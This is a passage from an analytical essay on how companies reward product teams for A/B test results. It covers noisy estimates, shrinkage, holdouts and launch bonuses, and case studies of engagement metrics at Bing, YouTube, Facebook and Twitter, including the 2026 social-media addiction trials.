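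They also ran simulations with 1,600 possible changes and 200,000 users, with at least 500 users in each test. Most of the changes were slightly harmful, and a few were very valuable. In one version the teams knew the true effects, and in the other their beliefs contained random errors. The table shows how much of the best achievable value the company lost.

| What teams know | Loss when credit follows the raw estimate | Loss with a 20% holdout |
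|---|---|---|
| The true effects | 7.4% | 1.0% |
| The true effects with random errors | 42.1% | 11.6% |

When teams had accurate knowledge and there was a holdout, the best threshold was zero, because teams had no reason to test bad changes. The company still needed a threshold if teams' beliefs contained errors, to screen out harmful changes they had tested in good faith. The simulated teams care only about credit, so the losses are probably larger than they would be among people who also want the product to do well.

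The second estimate in sample splitting is noisy. A 20% holdout in the chatbot test has a standard error of 1.54 points, so a change that truly adds half a point will often get a negative score. The proof holds only if the company subtracts those negative scores from the team's total. If the company counts them as zero, which managers may find kinder, a useless change that launches is credited with 0.6 points on average, and the team is again rewarded for noise.

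### Charging for each test

Soumalias and colleagues also propose a remedy that uses every user for the launch decision. The team still gets credit for the raw estimate, but the company deducts 0.058s for each test the team runs, which is what a useless change would earn on average in a test of that size. In the example of 100 small tests, the deduction is 0.058% per test and 5.8% in total, which exactly cancels the expected credit.

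After the deduction, the expected credit is zero for a change with no true effect and rises with the true effect, so helpful changes earn credit on average and harmful ones lose it. The company has to count every test, including those that don't lead to a launch, because a team that could leave out its failures would avoid most of the deductions.

This gives teams no reason to test useless changes, but it doesn't fully align their interests with the company's. For a small positive effect in a noisy test, the expected credit can be 5.6 times the expected true gain, while for a large effect the two are about equal. A team may therefore spread its users over tests of many slight improvements. In the worst case, Soumalias and colleagues can guarantee only about 18% of the best achievable value with this method, compared with 80% for a 20% holdout. The reported simulations don't cover the deduction.

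They call the deduction shrinkage, but the word usually means pulling each estimate towards the average of past results. Let m be the average true effect of a team's ideas, a the standard deviation of those true effects, and s the standard error of the test. Then

shrunken estimate = m + a²/(a² + s²) × (estimate − m).

If the chatbot team's ideas have an average effect of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the fraction is 0.34, and a measured gain of 1.5 points shrinks to about 0.5. The same gain from a test with a hundred times as many users would shrink only slightly. When m and a are correct, the shrunken estimate is the best guess of the true effect given the result. Selecting the winners afterwards doesn't bias the estimate, because it already accounts for how high the result was.

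### Fewer, larger tests at Amazon

In *Rewarding Noise*, Kessler (2026) asks how shrinkage would change what teams choose to test. The model has a product team and an owner responsible for a customer-facing part of the product. The owner decides how to score tests and what score a change needs to launch. The team decides how many tests to run and how ambitious its ideas should be. Greater ambition means a larger *a*, so more ideas turn out very good and more very bad. Running more tests makes each result noisier, and both ambition and extra tests use the team's limited resources.

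Under raw scoring, a team's credit depends on a² + s², the total spread of its estimates. The team gets the same credit whether that spread comes from ambition (a) or noise (s), and noise often takes less effort to produce. If the average idea has no effect, only a²/(a² + s²) of the team's credit comes from real gains. That fraction is 20% when a is half of s and 50% when they are equal.

Kessler proves that when a team maximises its raw credit, the owner would prefer it to run slightly fewer and more precise tests of more ambitious ideas. Switching to correct shrinkage gives the team a reason to move in that direction too. It fully aligns the team's preferences with the owner's if launches have no downsides that the team ignores, such as code that somebody else has to maintain.

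As the resources needed to run a test approach zero, a team under raw scoring moves towards running as many tests as possible of the least ambitious ideas. Automation and AI could therefore make the problem worse by making tests easier to run.

These results assume that the average idea isn't harmful, but most changes in the Meta simulations are harmful. The results also describe only the direction of a small shift, so they can't predict how far a real team would move.

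Amazon provides some evidence. Its experimentation platform, Weblab, had long reported shrunken estimates, but it assumed such a large variance of true effects that the results barely differed from the raw ones. Weblab updated that assumption in February 2024. In May, the owner of one high-traffic part of Amazon began using the new estimates for scoring and launches, and in September the software began blocking launches that didn't meet the new rules. Kessler compared US tests there from September 2023 to January 2024 with tests from the same months a year later, on two metrics, one the owner wanted to raise and one it wanted to protect.

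| | Change after the new rules |
|---|---|
| Number of tests | about 15% lower |
| Typical standard error | over 30% lower |
| Spread of true effects, main metric | roughly doubled |
| Spread of true effects, protected metric | about 60% higher |
| Signal-to-noise ratio (a/s), both metrics | more than doubled |
| Launches | over 50% lower |
| Estimated value of testing, both metrics | about 60% higher |

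Running 15% fewer tests on the same traffic would lower the standard error by only about 8%. Most of the improvement in precision must therefore have come from something else, such as longer tests or a larger share of users. If half as many launches produced 60% more value, the average launch was worth about three times as much as before.

The increase in value is calculated from the model, not measured in sales. It depends on the estimated spread of true effects, which was hard to measure before the change because the tests were noisy. The pre-change estimate is especially imprecise for the main metric. Only the protected metric shows a statistically significant rise in the signal-to-noise ratio. The general pattern held up in several checks, including leaving out extreme results and the largest product teams.

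Kessler also looked at another part of Amazon that kept raw scoring throughout. The number of tests rose there, but precision and the spread of true effects hardly changed, so a company-wide trend is less likely to explain the results.

But the owner changed the launch criteria at the same time as the scoring. Teams may have run larger tests because the new rules made it harder to launch, even if they cared little about how the company calculated their credit. A reorganisation could also have affected one part of Amazon and not the other. The data fit the theory well, but they can't show how much of the change came from the new scoring.

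### Paying for launches

Some companies reward the launch itself. *Increasing Profits by Inducing Greater Risk-Taking in Project Selection* (2025), an Amazon working paper by Ghosh and Taubinsky, also studies conflicts between product teams and owners. According to Kessler, the conflict in their model arises because the team prefers to launch features. Kessler's model builds on theirs, but the conflict comes from the scoring rule, which the owner can change.

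Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *False Positives and Innovation Incentives*, find that a fixed bonus for each launch can be the best contract, even though it seems to invite useless tests because 2.5% of them succeed by luck. In their model, an engineer knows more than the company about how good a feature might be and decides whether to test it. A test takes effort from the engineer and resources from the company. The company can pay a fixed bonus per launch, a share of the feature's long-run value, or both. If a launched feature turns out to be harmful, the company can charge the engineer for a share of the loss, up to a limit.

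Suppose a feature has a 50% chance of doing nothing and otherwise has an effect whose size only the engineer knows. Measured in standard errors of the test, the effort costs the engineer 0.1 and the test costs the company 0.4. By the model's formulas, the test is worth running if the possible effect is at least about 2. A feature at that limit has a 27% chance of launch, so a launch bonus of 0.1/0.27, or about 0.38, just repays the engineer's effort on average. Features with larger possible effects launch more often and earn the engineer more. A feature that certainly does nothing would earn an expected bonus of only 0.009, which is less than the engineer's cost of 0.1.

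The company could instead give the engineer 20% of the long-run value, matching the engineer's share of the costs. This also leads to the right tests, but the company always gives up a fifth of the net gain. With the bonus, it never gives up more than about 12%, because the payment doesn't grow when a feature is extremely valuable. Liu and colleagues prove that a pure bonus offers the best guarantee whenever the known default is that a feature has no effect. To support this assumption, they cite Berman and Van den Bulte's finding that most effects are null.

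The best contract changes if features are usually good enough to justify a test. An engineer may then also test features with a serious risk of harm, since a harmful feature sometimes passes by luck and the engineer bears only part of the loss. Depending on how much the company can charge the engineer for a harmful launch, the best contract may be a share of value or a mixture of share and bonus, or there may be no contract that guarantees the company a positive fraction of the gain. If the company knows even less about the possible effects, it can guarantee itself something only on sufficiently profitable tests, and the best contract for those combines a bonus with a share.

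The favourable result for bonuses is consistent with the Meta and Amazon papers because Liu and colleagues assume that the company fixes both the noise in each test and the launch threshold. An engineer therefore can't divide the traffic among a hundred small tests. The bonus is also flat, so it doesn't increase with a lucky estimate. The result also depends on testing taking enough effort to discourage useless tests. In the example, if new tools cut that effort by more than about 90% and the bonus stayed at 0.38, engineers would profit from testing features that do nothing. The company would have to lower the bonus as testing became easier.

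### Accurate credit for the wrong metric

Sample splitting, test charges and shrinkage are all meant to match a team's credit to the true effect on the metric. They don't correct for differences between the metric and the product's purpose, so a team would still get credit for return visits that benefited nobody.

The Amazon data have the same limit. Kessler doesn't identify the main metric, and the estimated 60% increase is in the metrics' own units. A larger spread of true effects means that teams found changes that moved those metrics further. The figures would look the same whether teams had found better ideas for customers or more effective ways to raise a number.

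More accurate credit could widen the gap between metric and purpose. A team that no longer gets credit for noise has more reason to look for the largest true effects on the metric, and the change with the largest effect can leave users worse off, as in the earlier example with 100 possible changes. The team would still get no credit for work the metric doesn't measure, which is the problem in Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model.

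The share of long-run value in Liu and colleagues' model would address this if the company could observe that value, which they assume it eventually can. A real company usually has to estimate it from other measurements, such as renewals or a holdout that keeps some users on the old version for months. These can show whether a gain in the return rate lasts, but a lasting gain doesn't necessarily benefit users.

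## What happened in recommender systems and search engines?

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a Bing experiment in which a bug showed one group of users very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, and these were the numbers Microsoft most wanted to raise.

### Why worse results looked like success

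Bing's senior executives had two main long-term goals, query share and revenue per search, and many project teams had incentives to increase them. Query share is the number of distinct queries people enter on Bing in a month, divided by the number they enter on all search engines. The bug raised queries per user by 10% and revenue per user by 30%, so revenue per search must have risen by roughly 18% (1.30/1.10 ≈ 1.18). A team judged on these two goals would have looked successful on both.

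People who didn't find an answer in the main results searched again, which increased the number of queries. They also clicked more ads, because the ads were now more relevant than the results around them.

The gain was real, large and statistically significant, so measuring it again on a holdout would probably have confirmed it. The only problem was that the metrics did not match the purpose of a search engine. The analysts could see this because they had found a bug and the results were plainly bad. A ranking change that made results only slightly worse might have raised the same metrics by a percent or two, and a team could easily have mistaken it for an improvement.

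### Why Bing chose sessions per user

To find a better metric, Kohavi and colleagues split the number of distinct queries in a month into three factors:

queries = users × (sessions / user) × (queries / session).

A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity.

The number of users can't serve as a metric in an experiment, because the company decides how many people go into each group. Queries per session is ambiguous. It may rise because people need more attempts to find an answer, and it may fall because they found it sooner or gave up. Bing's goal is to lower this number, but only if people still complete their tasks. Bing also aims to increase sessions per user, because satisfied people come back more often. Sessions per user became a key part of the main metric for Bing's experiments.

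Suppose a typical user has 10 sessions a month with 2 queries each, or 20 queries in total. With the bug, the user needs 2.2 queries per session, or 22 in total. If the poor results later reduce the user's sessions to 8, the total falls to 17.6. The 10% gain in queries disappears once sessions fall by 9%. But if each session continues to earn 30% more, revenue stays above its old level until sessions have fallen by 23%, so it can still be up long after people have started to leave.

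Sessions per user can also rise when a search fails, because someone who gives up and tries again an hour later starts a second session. Kohavi and colleagues would have preferred to count tasks per user but had no good way to identify tasks. They also assume that a better experience will attract more users, which this kind of experiment can't test.

A metric closer to the product's purpose may not reduce noise much either. For several of Bing's key metrics, running an experiment longer did not make the estimated percentage change more precise, so a team using such a metric can't reduce the winner's curse by extending the experiment.

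### Local gains and delayed losses

A team responsible for one part of a page can gain credit by taking clicks from another part. Dmitriev and colleagues report that the overall click-through rate of a search page, the share of page views that lead to a click, is very hard to increase, but the rate for a single element is easy to increase at the expense of the others. If a company credits each team with the clicks on its own element, the credited gains can add up to far more than the gain for the page.

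A local metric can also make a useful change look bad. In an experiment on MSN's main page, Microsoft moved a group of links from near the bottom to a higher position, and the group's click-through rate fell by 40%. The rate fell because the page displayed the links three times as often, while clicks on them rose by only 74%. Total clicks on the page barely changed, but revenue rose because these links earned more than the ones that lost clicks. A team rewarded for the group's click-through rate would have had a reason to oppose the move. The figures don't show whether readers preferred the new layout.

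Linden (2012), responding to the Bing example, recalls that pop-up ads at Amazon won A/B tests because they raised revenue in the very short term, and that they stayed on the site for months. Amazon removed them only after Linden and colleagues could show that the ads were making customers less happy and reducing long-term revenue. This account is a brief recollection, not a study.

### YouTube's switch from views to watch time

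YouTube also used to count users' failed attempts as successes. When the engineer Cristos Goodrow took charge of its search and recommendations in early 2011, his team put views above everything else. They trained the recommendation system to maximise clicks, and views surged.

Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*, based on an interview with Goodrow, describes how the team came to doubt this success. Many people were hopping from one video to the next instead of finishing long ones, and each disappointing video counted as another view. For example, someone looking for footage of a fight might click on a picture of a punch and find a man in his living room talking about the fight.

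On 15 March 2012 the YouTube team made watch time the deciding factor in what to recommend. Views fell by about 20%. Goodrow recalls moments of panic, until the data showed that as many people were visiting as before and that watch time was rising. Search ranking may have changed later than recommendations, since Adweek's *YouTube Puts More Focus On Time Watched Over Views* describes the search change as a separate step after August.

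That August, YouTube told creators in a post that total viewing time had increased immediately. The company took this as a sign that people were happier with the videos they found, and said it would also create more opportunities for revenue. Watch time therefore served both YouTube's business and its viewers, at least as long as people were glad to have spent the time.

Outside figures make the early result less certain. Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks* reported in 2012 that total time on the site had fallen along with views. It put the average time per video at 3.95 minutes, up 17% from 3.39 in January. With 20% fewer views, total time would have fallen by about 7%. But these figures come from different sources and may not cover the same period, and Softpedia seems to have inferred the fall in total time from the fall in views.

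The switch hurt some people who made videos for a living. One told Goodrow that they had quit their job to make videos and could no longer pay the mortgage. Goodrow said the videos were misleading. Such creators had adapted to the old metric, as in the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law, and others were already trying to adapt to the new one. Some made their videos shorter so viewers would watch a larger share of them, while others made them longer to collect more minutes. YouTube warned that both tactics could fail, because its system ranked videos by their contribution to the whole viewing session and viewers had more time to leave during a longer video.

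### The goal of a billion hours a day

Watch time soon became a goal for the whole company. In autumn 2012, YouTube's chief executive, Salar Kamangar, and his deputies set a target of a billion hours a day by the end of 2016, according to Efrati's *YouTube Revenue Lags Forecasts as Competition Mounts*. In August 2012, the company had reported just over 4 billion hours a month, or about 130 million a day. Reaching the target on time required growth of nearly 60% a year.

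Susan Wojcicki, who became chief executive in 2014, embraced the target. She later said it "gave our tech people a North Star", according to a passage from the investor John Doerr's book quoted in Bergen's *YouTube Executives Ignored Warnings, Letting Toxic Videos Run Rampant*. YouTube reached a billion hours in October 2016. The company announced this in Google's *You know what's cool* (2017) and repeated its view that watch time was a better guide than views to whether people enjoyed a video.

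In 2019 Bloomberg reported that a preoccupation with viewing time and other measures of engagement had kept YouTube's executives from acting when staff warned them about extreme and misleading videos. The report drew on conversations with more than twenty current and former employees. According to Business Insider's summary of their account, YouTube ignored warnings and shelved product changes that could have limited the spread of such videos.

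YouTube replied that tackling misinformation and harmful content was its top priority. A spokesperson also said that extreme content generally doesn't perform well on the site. Gizmodo's *YouTube Says ‘Extreme’ Videos Don’t Do Well* called this reply strange. If people don't watch extreme videos, a system that maximises watch time would have no reason to favour them.

In a 2021 post for YouTube, Goodrow wrote that users upload far more videos claiming that the Earth is flat than that it is round, but that flat-earth videos get far fewer views on average. This is weak evidence that flat-earth videos don't hold viewers' attention. A personalised system shows a video mainly to people who are likely to watch it, so a video can have few views in total and still hold the attention of the people who see it recommended.

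In 2015, three years after switching to watch time, YouTube noticed sensationalist tabloid content on users' homepages. Goodrow reports that when the company demoted salacious and tabloid-style videos, watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months, compared with placing no limits on them. The system may have been promoting videos that increased viewing at first but reduced it over the following months, much as Amazon's pop-ups raised revenue at first. If so, part of the remedy was to measure the same metric for longer.

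### Surveys and human raters at YouTube

A longer test still can't distinguish time that people value from time they regret. Goodrow admits to sometimes staying up late watching random videos instead of learning a language. To measure the difference, YouTube began asking users to rate videos from one to five stars, and it counts only time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Half an hour on a five-star video and half an hour on a two-star video add an hour to watch time but only half an hour to valued watchtime.

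Most people don't rate most videos, so YouTube trained a model on survey answers to predict the missing ratings, much like a chatbot's reward model. The recommendation system uses these predictions alongside clicks, watch time, likes and shares. YouTube checks the predictions against survey answers it kept out of training. Those answers come only from people who respond to surveys, and people who never respond may have different tastes.

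Satisfaction can also conflict with quality. Goodrow points out that someone may be very satisfied with a video that claims the Earth is flat, but YouTube doesn't want to recommend it. For news and information, the company asks trained raters to judge how accurate and trustworthy videos are, and it consults experts, such as doctors on health. It then trains models to extend these judgements to all videos. YouTube demotes videos that the models class as borderline, meaning close to breaking the site's rules.

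After YouTube began demoting borderline videos in 2019, US watch time on such videos fell by 70% when they were recommended from channels people did not subscribe to. This is a large effect on the videos the company could identify, but the figure is probably a poor guide to videos the models failed to recognise, since those would not be counted.

### Facebook's engagement test for new models

*How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation* (Hao, 2021) reports that Facebook did not launch models that reduced engagement too much. Hao spoke to executives and to current and former employees, many of whom asked to remain anonymous. Zuckerberg has publicly said that Facebook's purpose is to connect people, but its teams measured success largely by how much people used the site. One of their metrics was L6/7, the fraction of people who had logged in on six of the previous seven days. To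 raise it, teams experimented with the content and frequency of notifications.

Machine learning made such experiments much faster. By mid-2016 more than a quarter of Facebook's engineers were using an internal tool to build models, and they had trained over a million. Krishna Gade, who managed engineering for the news feed from 2016 to 2018, told Hao that teams tried each new model on a small share of users and measured its effect on likes, comments and shares. They discarded models that lowered engagement too much and kept monitoring the ones they launched. Every few days, Gade's engineers received an alert that likes or comments were down, then looked for the cause and decided whether any model needed retraining.

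Models for catching posts that broke Facebook's rules went through the same process. Engagement was a guardrail metric, but it could conflict with the purpose of these models. Suppose that rule-breaking posts attract 3% of all comments, that people wouldn't comment on something else instead, and that the company rejects any model that reduces comments by more than 1%. A model that catches a third of these posts would just pass, while one that catches all of them would fail. Hao doesn't report how large a drop Facebook would accept, so the actual rule may have been more lenient.

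In 2016 Monica Lee, a researcher at Facebook, reported internally that 64% of all joins to extremist groups were due to the site's recommendation tools. Without the equivalent figure for ordinary groups, we can't tell whether the tools favoured extremist ones.

In 2017 Chris Cox, then the chief product officer, set up a task force on political polarisation. It found that maximising engagement was correlated with polarisation, and concluded that reducing polarisation would lower engagement. The task force proposed changes such as recommending a more diverse range of groups, and described some of its ideas as "antigrowth". Most of the proposals went no further, and the task force disbanded. A former researcher who joined in 2018 told Hao that repeated studies had confirmed that models maximising engagement increase polarisation. Randomised tests of engagement-based ranking provide stronger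 evidence of its effect on polarisation than the researcher's anonymous account or the task force's correlation.

In November 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the founder and chief executive of Facebook, acknowledged part of the problem by publishing a chart in which posts received more engagement the closer they came to breaking Facebook's rules. His solution was to train models to detect these borderline posts and then show them to fewer people.

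This correction kept engagement as the goal of the main ranking system. Hao objects that detection models need thousands or even millions of examples before they recognise a new kind of harmful post. Until then, the ranking system can keep promoting it. In an interview with GBH, Hao said the team responsible for catching misinformation was treating a symptom, because Facebook was still rewarding inflammatory content and then trying to catch it.

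Facebook disputed several parts of Hao's article. A spokesperson said work on misinformation was spread across teams with the relevant expertise. The company denied building its Responsible AI team to protect growth or prepare for regulation. It could not find documentation for one proposal Hao describes, which was to stop maximising engagement alone for users who showed possible signs of depression. Facebook's replies in the article do not address the claim that it discarded models for reducing engagement too much.

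Hao reports that Facebook directly tied pay incentives to engagement and growth metrics. Performance reviews and salaries also depended on completing projects, so employees learned to abandon projects that managers resisted, and managers often resisted those that lowered engagement. This second incentive can discourage such projects even if nobody's bonus depends on a metric, because a team gets little credit for a model that the company refuses to launch.

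### Time-spent goals in court

Executives had to answer questions about these goals under oath in a Los Angeles lawsuit. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley or KGM, accused Meta and Google of harming her mental health as a child by designing Instagram and YouTube to be addictive. Meta owns both Facebook and Instagram.

Zuckerberg testified on 18 February 2026. Kaley's lawyer, Mark Lanier, reminded jurors that Zuckerberg had told Congress that Instagram's team had no goals to increase the time people spent. Lanier then showed them emails from 2014 and 2015 in which Zuckerberg aimed to raise time spent by double-digit percentages, according to Reuters' *Zuckerberg Testifies in Youth Screen Addiction Trial* (2026). Good Morning America (2026) describes a 2016 email with an aim of 12% over three years.

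Zuckerberg agreed that Meta once had goals to increase time spent, but denied having misled Congress. Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial* (2026) reports his testimony that he later decided teams should focus on "utility and value instead". Lanier also produced more recent "milestones", in which daily use of Instagram rose from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 minutes by 2026. Zuckerberg described time spent as a "proxy" for whether people found the service valuable, and distinguished using it that way from giving a team a goal to increase it.

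Whether a milestone differs from a target depends on how the company uses the number. A milestone used only to forecast demand gives a product team little reason to change its work, but if managers ask the team to explain every shortfall, it acts as a target whatever they call it. The testimony doesn't show which of these happened at Instagram.

Zuckerberg assumed that people use something more if it is valuable, according to *Zuckerberg on whether addictive things get used more* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026). Lanier also challenged this proxy, asking whether people would use something more if it were addictive. Zuckerberg accepted that this could be true but did not think it applied to Instagram. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, value and addictiveness can each produce the same increase in session length, so data on time spent could not have settled the disagreement.

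The trial then turned to YouTube's billion-hour goal. Goodrow, by then a vice-president of engineering, testified on 23 February and defended the goal as a measure of value to users (Dinzeo, 2026, *YouTube executive pressed about 1-billion-hour watch time goal at Calif. trial*). Lanier pointed out that Goodrow's compensation rose with the company's share price. Goodrow replied that "YouTube is not designed to maximize time", according to Dawn. He also said YouTube would see relentless scrolling as a failure (Channels TV, 2026, *YouTube exec says goal was viewer value not addiction*).

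In 2012, however, YouTube told creators that it was focusing its suggestions on videos that increased the time people spent watching. Goodrow's statement could still be accurate for the 2026 system, which also uses surveys and quality ratings, but it would be harder to defend for the years when the company was pursuing a billion hours.

On 25 March the jury found Meta and Google negligent and awarded Kaley $6 million, half of it in punitive damages. Meta was liable for 70%, or $4.2 million (Michigan Public, *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial*, 2026). Both companies denied that their products had caused Kaley's problems, which their lawyers blamed on a difficult childhood. They said they would appeal (Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in first California state-level test case*, 2026). In June the judge refused to overturn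 the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). The jury ruled on responsibility for harm to one person, not on how either company rewarded its engineers.

A second trial, over state governments' claims against Meta, began in federal court in Oakland in August. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineer, testified that the company's culture put user numbers ahead of child safety (Ruwitch, 2026, *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta*). Meta argued that jurors should consider only narrower claims about privacy and consumer protection (Daily Journal, 2026, *Meta, states clash over what is on trial in youth addiction case*).

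The trial ended without a verdict on 26 August, when Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and strengthen its child-safety measures. The agreement settled claims by 47 states, according to PBS's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). OPB's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (2026) reports that users will be able to choose a feed that an algorithm doesn't personalise. Meta must also accept an independent auditor with wide access to information. Offering the alternative feed doesn't require Meta to change how it judges the teams that build the personalised one.

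### Company goals and team rewards

A company-wide goal doesn't show how managers rewarded a given team. The billion-hour target and Zuckerberg's emails are good evidence of what leaders wanted, especially since both companies acknowledge that the goals existed. To connect those goals to a team's decisions, an outsider would need performance reviews, promotion cases or launch rules that mention the metric. Goodrow's shares are a weak connection because one recommendation project can have only a small effect on the share price of a company as large as Google's parent.

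The evidence from Bing and Facebook is more directly about teams' incentives. Kohavi and colleagues, who worked at Microsoft at the time, wrote that many Bing projects had incentives to raise query share and revenue, and Hao reports that Facebook tied pay to engagement. Neither account includes the size of the rewards or how they were calculated, so we can't tell how much a team stood to gain from a higher metric.

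Lawyers also select the documents they present at trial. Lanier chose emails that helped Kaley's case, and Meta's lawyer responded with internal messages about users' well-being. Employees who speak to reporters may have had worse experiences than their colleagues. Such evidence can establish that a decision took place, but it can't reliably show how often similar decisions occurred.

Even complete pay records might not show that the rewards caused the decisions. YouTube and Facebook make money from advertising, so their leaders had reason to favour engaging models even if every engineer received a fixed salary. At Bing, a bug raised queries and revenue although nobody was trying to inflate them.

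To isolate the effect of a reward, researchers need a comparison, such as what the same teams launched before and after a company changed how it judged them. Amazon's new scoring rules allowed such a comparison, but they only corrected for noisy estimates and did not change the metric. Meta's move away from time goals could show the effect of changing the metric, but the company would have to disclose when each team's goals changed and the full results of the tests that team ran before and after.

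## How far apart are what people engage with and what they value?

To measure this distance, researchers need to know how a platform ranked posts for engagement and what users think of the same posts. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) collected both on Twitter (now X) in February 2023 for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*.

### An audit of Twitter's ranking

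Twitter ranked tweets by predicting how each user would react to them. In April 2023, its algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as retweeting, replying and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes. Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American users through a paid online survey platform. Each user installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets the algorithm had picked and hid them. For comparison, the researchers also collected a chronological feed of the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed.

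Participants then answered questions about all of these tweets in random order. They said which emotions the author expressed, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it. If a tweet was political, they also rated how partisan it was, whether the author was hostile to the other political side, and how they now felt about each side.

The table shows how the algorithmic feed differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much scores varied in the chronological feed. By a common rule of thumb, a difference of 0.2 SD is small and 0.5 SD is medium.

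| Outcome | Difference (SD) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other side | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Twitter already knew from its own A/B tests that people spent more time on the site with the algorithmic feed. But users themselves judged it only slightly better than showing the newest tweets, and worse for political tweets.

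Readers felt slightly happier with the algorithm (0.12 SD), but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. The researchers had expected it to make readers happier and less angry, because platforms test their algorithms for retention and people should return more often to a site that puts them in a good mood. Testing for retention evidently doesn't filter out content that upsets people.

The winner's curse is unlikely to explain these differences, because the researchers chose their 26 outcomes in advance and reported all the results. The results were similar when GPT-4, a language model, rated the tweets' tone and political content.

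The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. Answering questions about twenty tweets is also different from scrolling past them, and some participants may have grown tired. The study may also understate the algorithm's effect, because people follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them, so even the chronological feed partly reflects its earlier recommendations.

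### Ranking by what users say they want

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed that ranked tweets by whether users said they wanted to see more like them. A tweet scored 1 for yes, 0 for indifferent and −1 for no. Each user's feed contained the ten highest-scoring of the twenty or so tweets they had rated, with ties broken at random. Compared with Twitter's algorithm, this feed reduced anger, sadness and anxiety, increased happiness, and included fewer partisan or hostile tweets.

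However, the feed became less partisan mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. It also contained less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much towards the other side as before. A team that optimized for answers to this survey question instead of engagement might please its users partly by showing them fewer opposing views.

A small change reduced this side effect. Many tweets tied because there were only three possible scores. When the researchers broke ties in favor of non-hostile tweets, instead of at random, hostile content fell sharply and the feed no longer increased users' exposure to their own side.

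The simulation used only about twenty tweets, roughly half of which Twitter had selected for engagement. A real platform has many more to choose from, which might include civil tweets from the other side that users would welcome. The same person scored each tweet and reported how it felt to read, so a general dislike of a tweet could have affected both answers. That would exaggerate the emotional benefit of ranking by those scores.

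### Likes, reposts and replies

Some kinds of engagement fit people's values much better than others. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) studied 715 American users of X in September and October 2024. The researchers asked participants about their personal values, using a standard list of 19 that includes caring, tradition and the preservation of nature. They used a language model to label the values expressed in posts from the participants' feeds.

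For each user, the researchers ranked the 19 values by personal importance, by how often posts from followed accounts expressed them, and by how strongly X's algorithm favoured posts expressing them. Users' personal rankings had an average rank correlation of 0.30 with the posts from followed accounts, but −0.15 with the algorithm's choices among those posts. This means people followed accounts that matched their values fairly well, but the algorithm tended to pick the posts from those accounts that matched their values less.

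The mismatch was mostly among Democrats, at −0.23, compared with −0.04 among Republicans. In a replication, the figures were −0.20 and +0.04, so there is little evidence that the algorithm conflicted with Republicans' values.

To find out why, Epstein and colleagues looked at the values in posts that participants reacted to over the next 24 hours.

| Reaction | Correlation with own values, Democrats | Correlation with own values, Republicans |
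|---|---|---|
| Repost | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Like | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Reply | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People often reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of the reactions, but code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If every other reaction counted as a like, replies at that weight would make up about two thirds of the total score. A team rewarded for raising such a score could earn its reward by provoking arguments.

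This explanation is tentative. The data contain only 961 labelled reactions from 149 people, so about 65 would be replies, and the researchers didn't test whether replying causes the algorithm to show more posts that conflict with a user's values. People's values also differ from what they find worth reading. Someone who values caring above personal success may still enjoy posts about successful athletes.

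### Using one clear signal to interpret the others

If reactions vary this much in meaning, a platform has to decide how much each should count. Engineers often set these weights by hand. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, proposed a way to estimate what each reaction indicates about value and applied it to Twitter notifications.

The method treats value as a hidden variable V for each notification, equal to 1 if the user values it and 0 if not. Estimating V requires an anchor, one reaction whose meaning is nearly certain. The researchers chose "See less often", a button users can press to receive fewer notifications of that kind. They assume nobody presses it on a notification they value.

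Most people who dislike a notification never press the button, but the rate at which people press it still helps to show how many notifications in a group are unwanted. Suppose users press it on 2% of the unvalued notifications they click, but on only 0.2% of the notifications they both click and reply to. Then

P(V = 0 | click and reply) = 0.2% / 2% = 10%,

so users value the other 90%. This assumes that once somebody has clicked on an unvalued notification, replying doesn't change the chance that they press the button.

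The calculation also needs to know how often people click on notifications they don't value. The researchers estimated this from two sets of past data, one with notifications sent at random and one with notifications chosen by an algorithm. They assumed that users valued none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones. Suppose users clicked on 7% of the random notifications and 10% of the chosen ones. The click rate for valued notifications must then be 13%, because half at 13% and half at 7% average 10%. This gives

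P(V = 1 | click) = (0.5 × 13%) / 10% = 65%.

These click rates are invented, but the model's actual estimate for a click is also 65%. The result depends heavily on the assumption about random notifications. If users had valued a fifth of them, the same click rates would give 75% instead of 65%.

For other reactions, the estimated probability that the user valued the notification was 77% after watching a video, 84% after clicking a link, 93% after replying and 95% after staying on the tweet for more than 12 seconds. The estimate for the same reaction also varied with the situation. When people spent a long time in the app, the probability was 91% if they had opened Twitter from a notification on their phone's home screen, but only 64% if they had clicked on the notification inside the app, since they were already there and might have stayed anyway.

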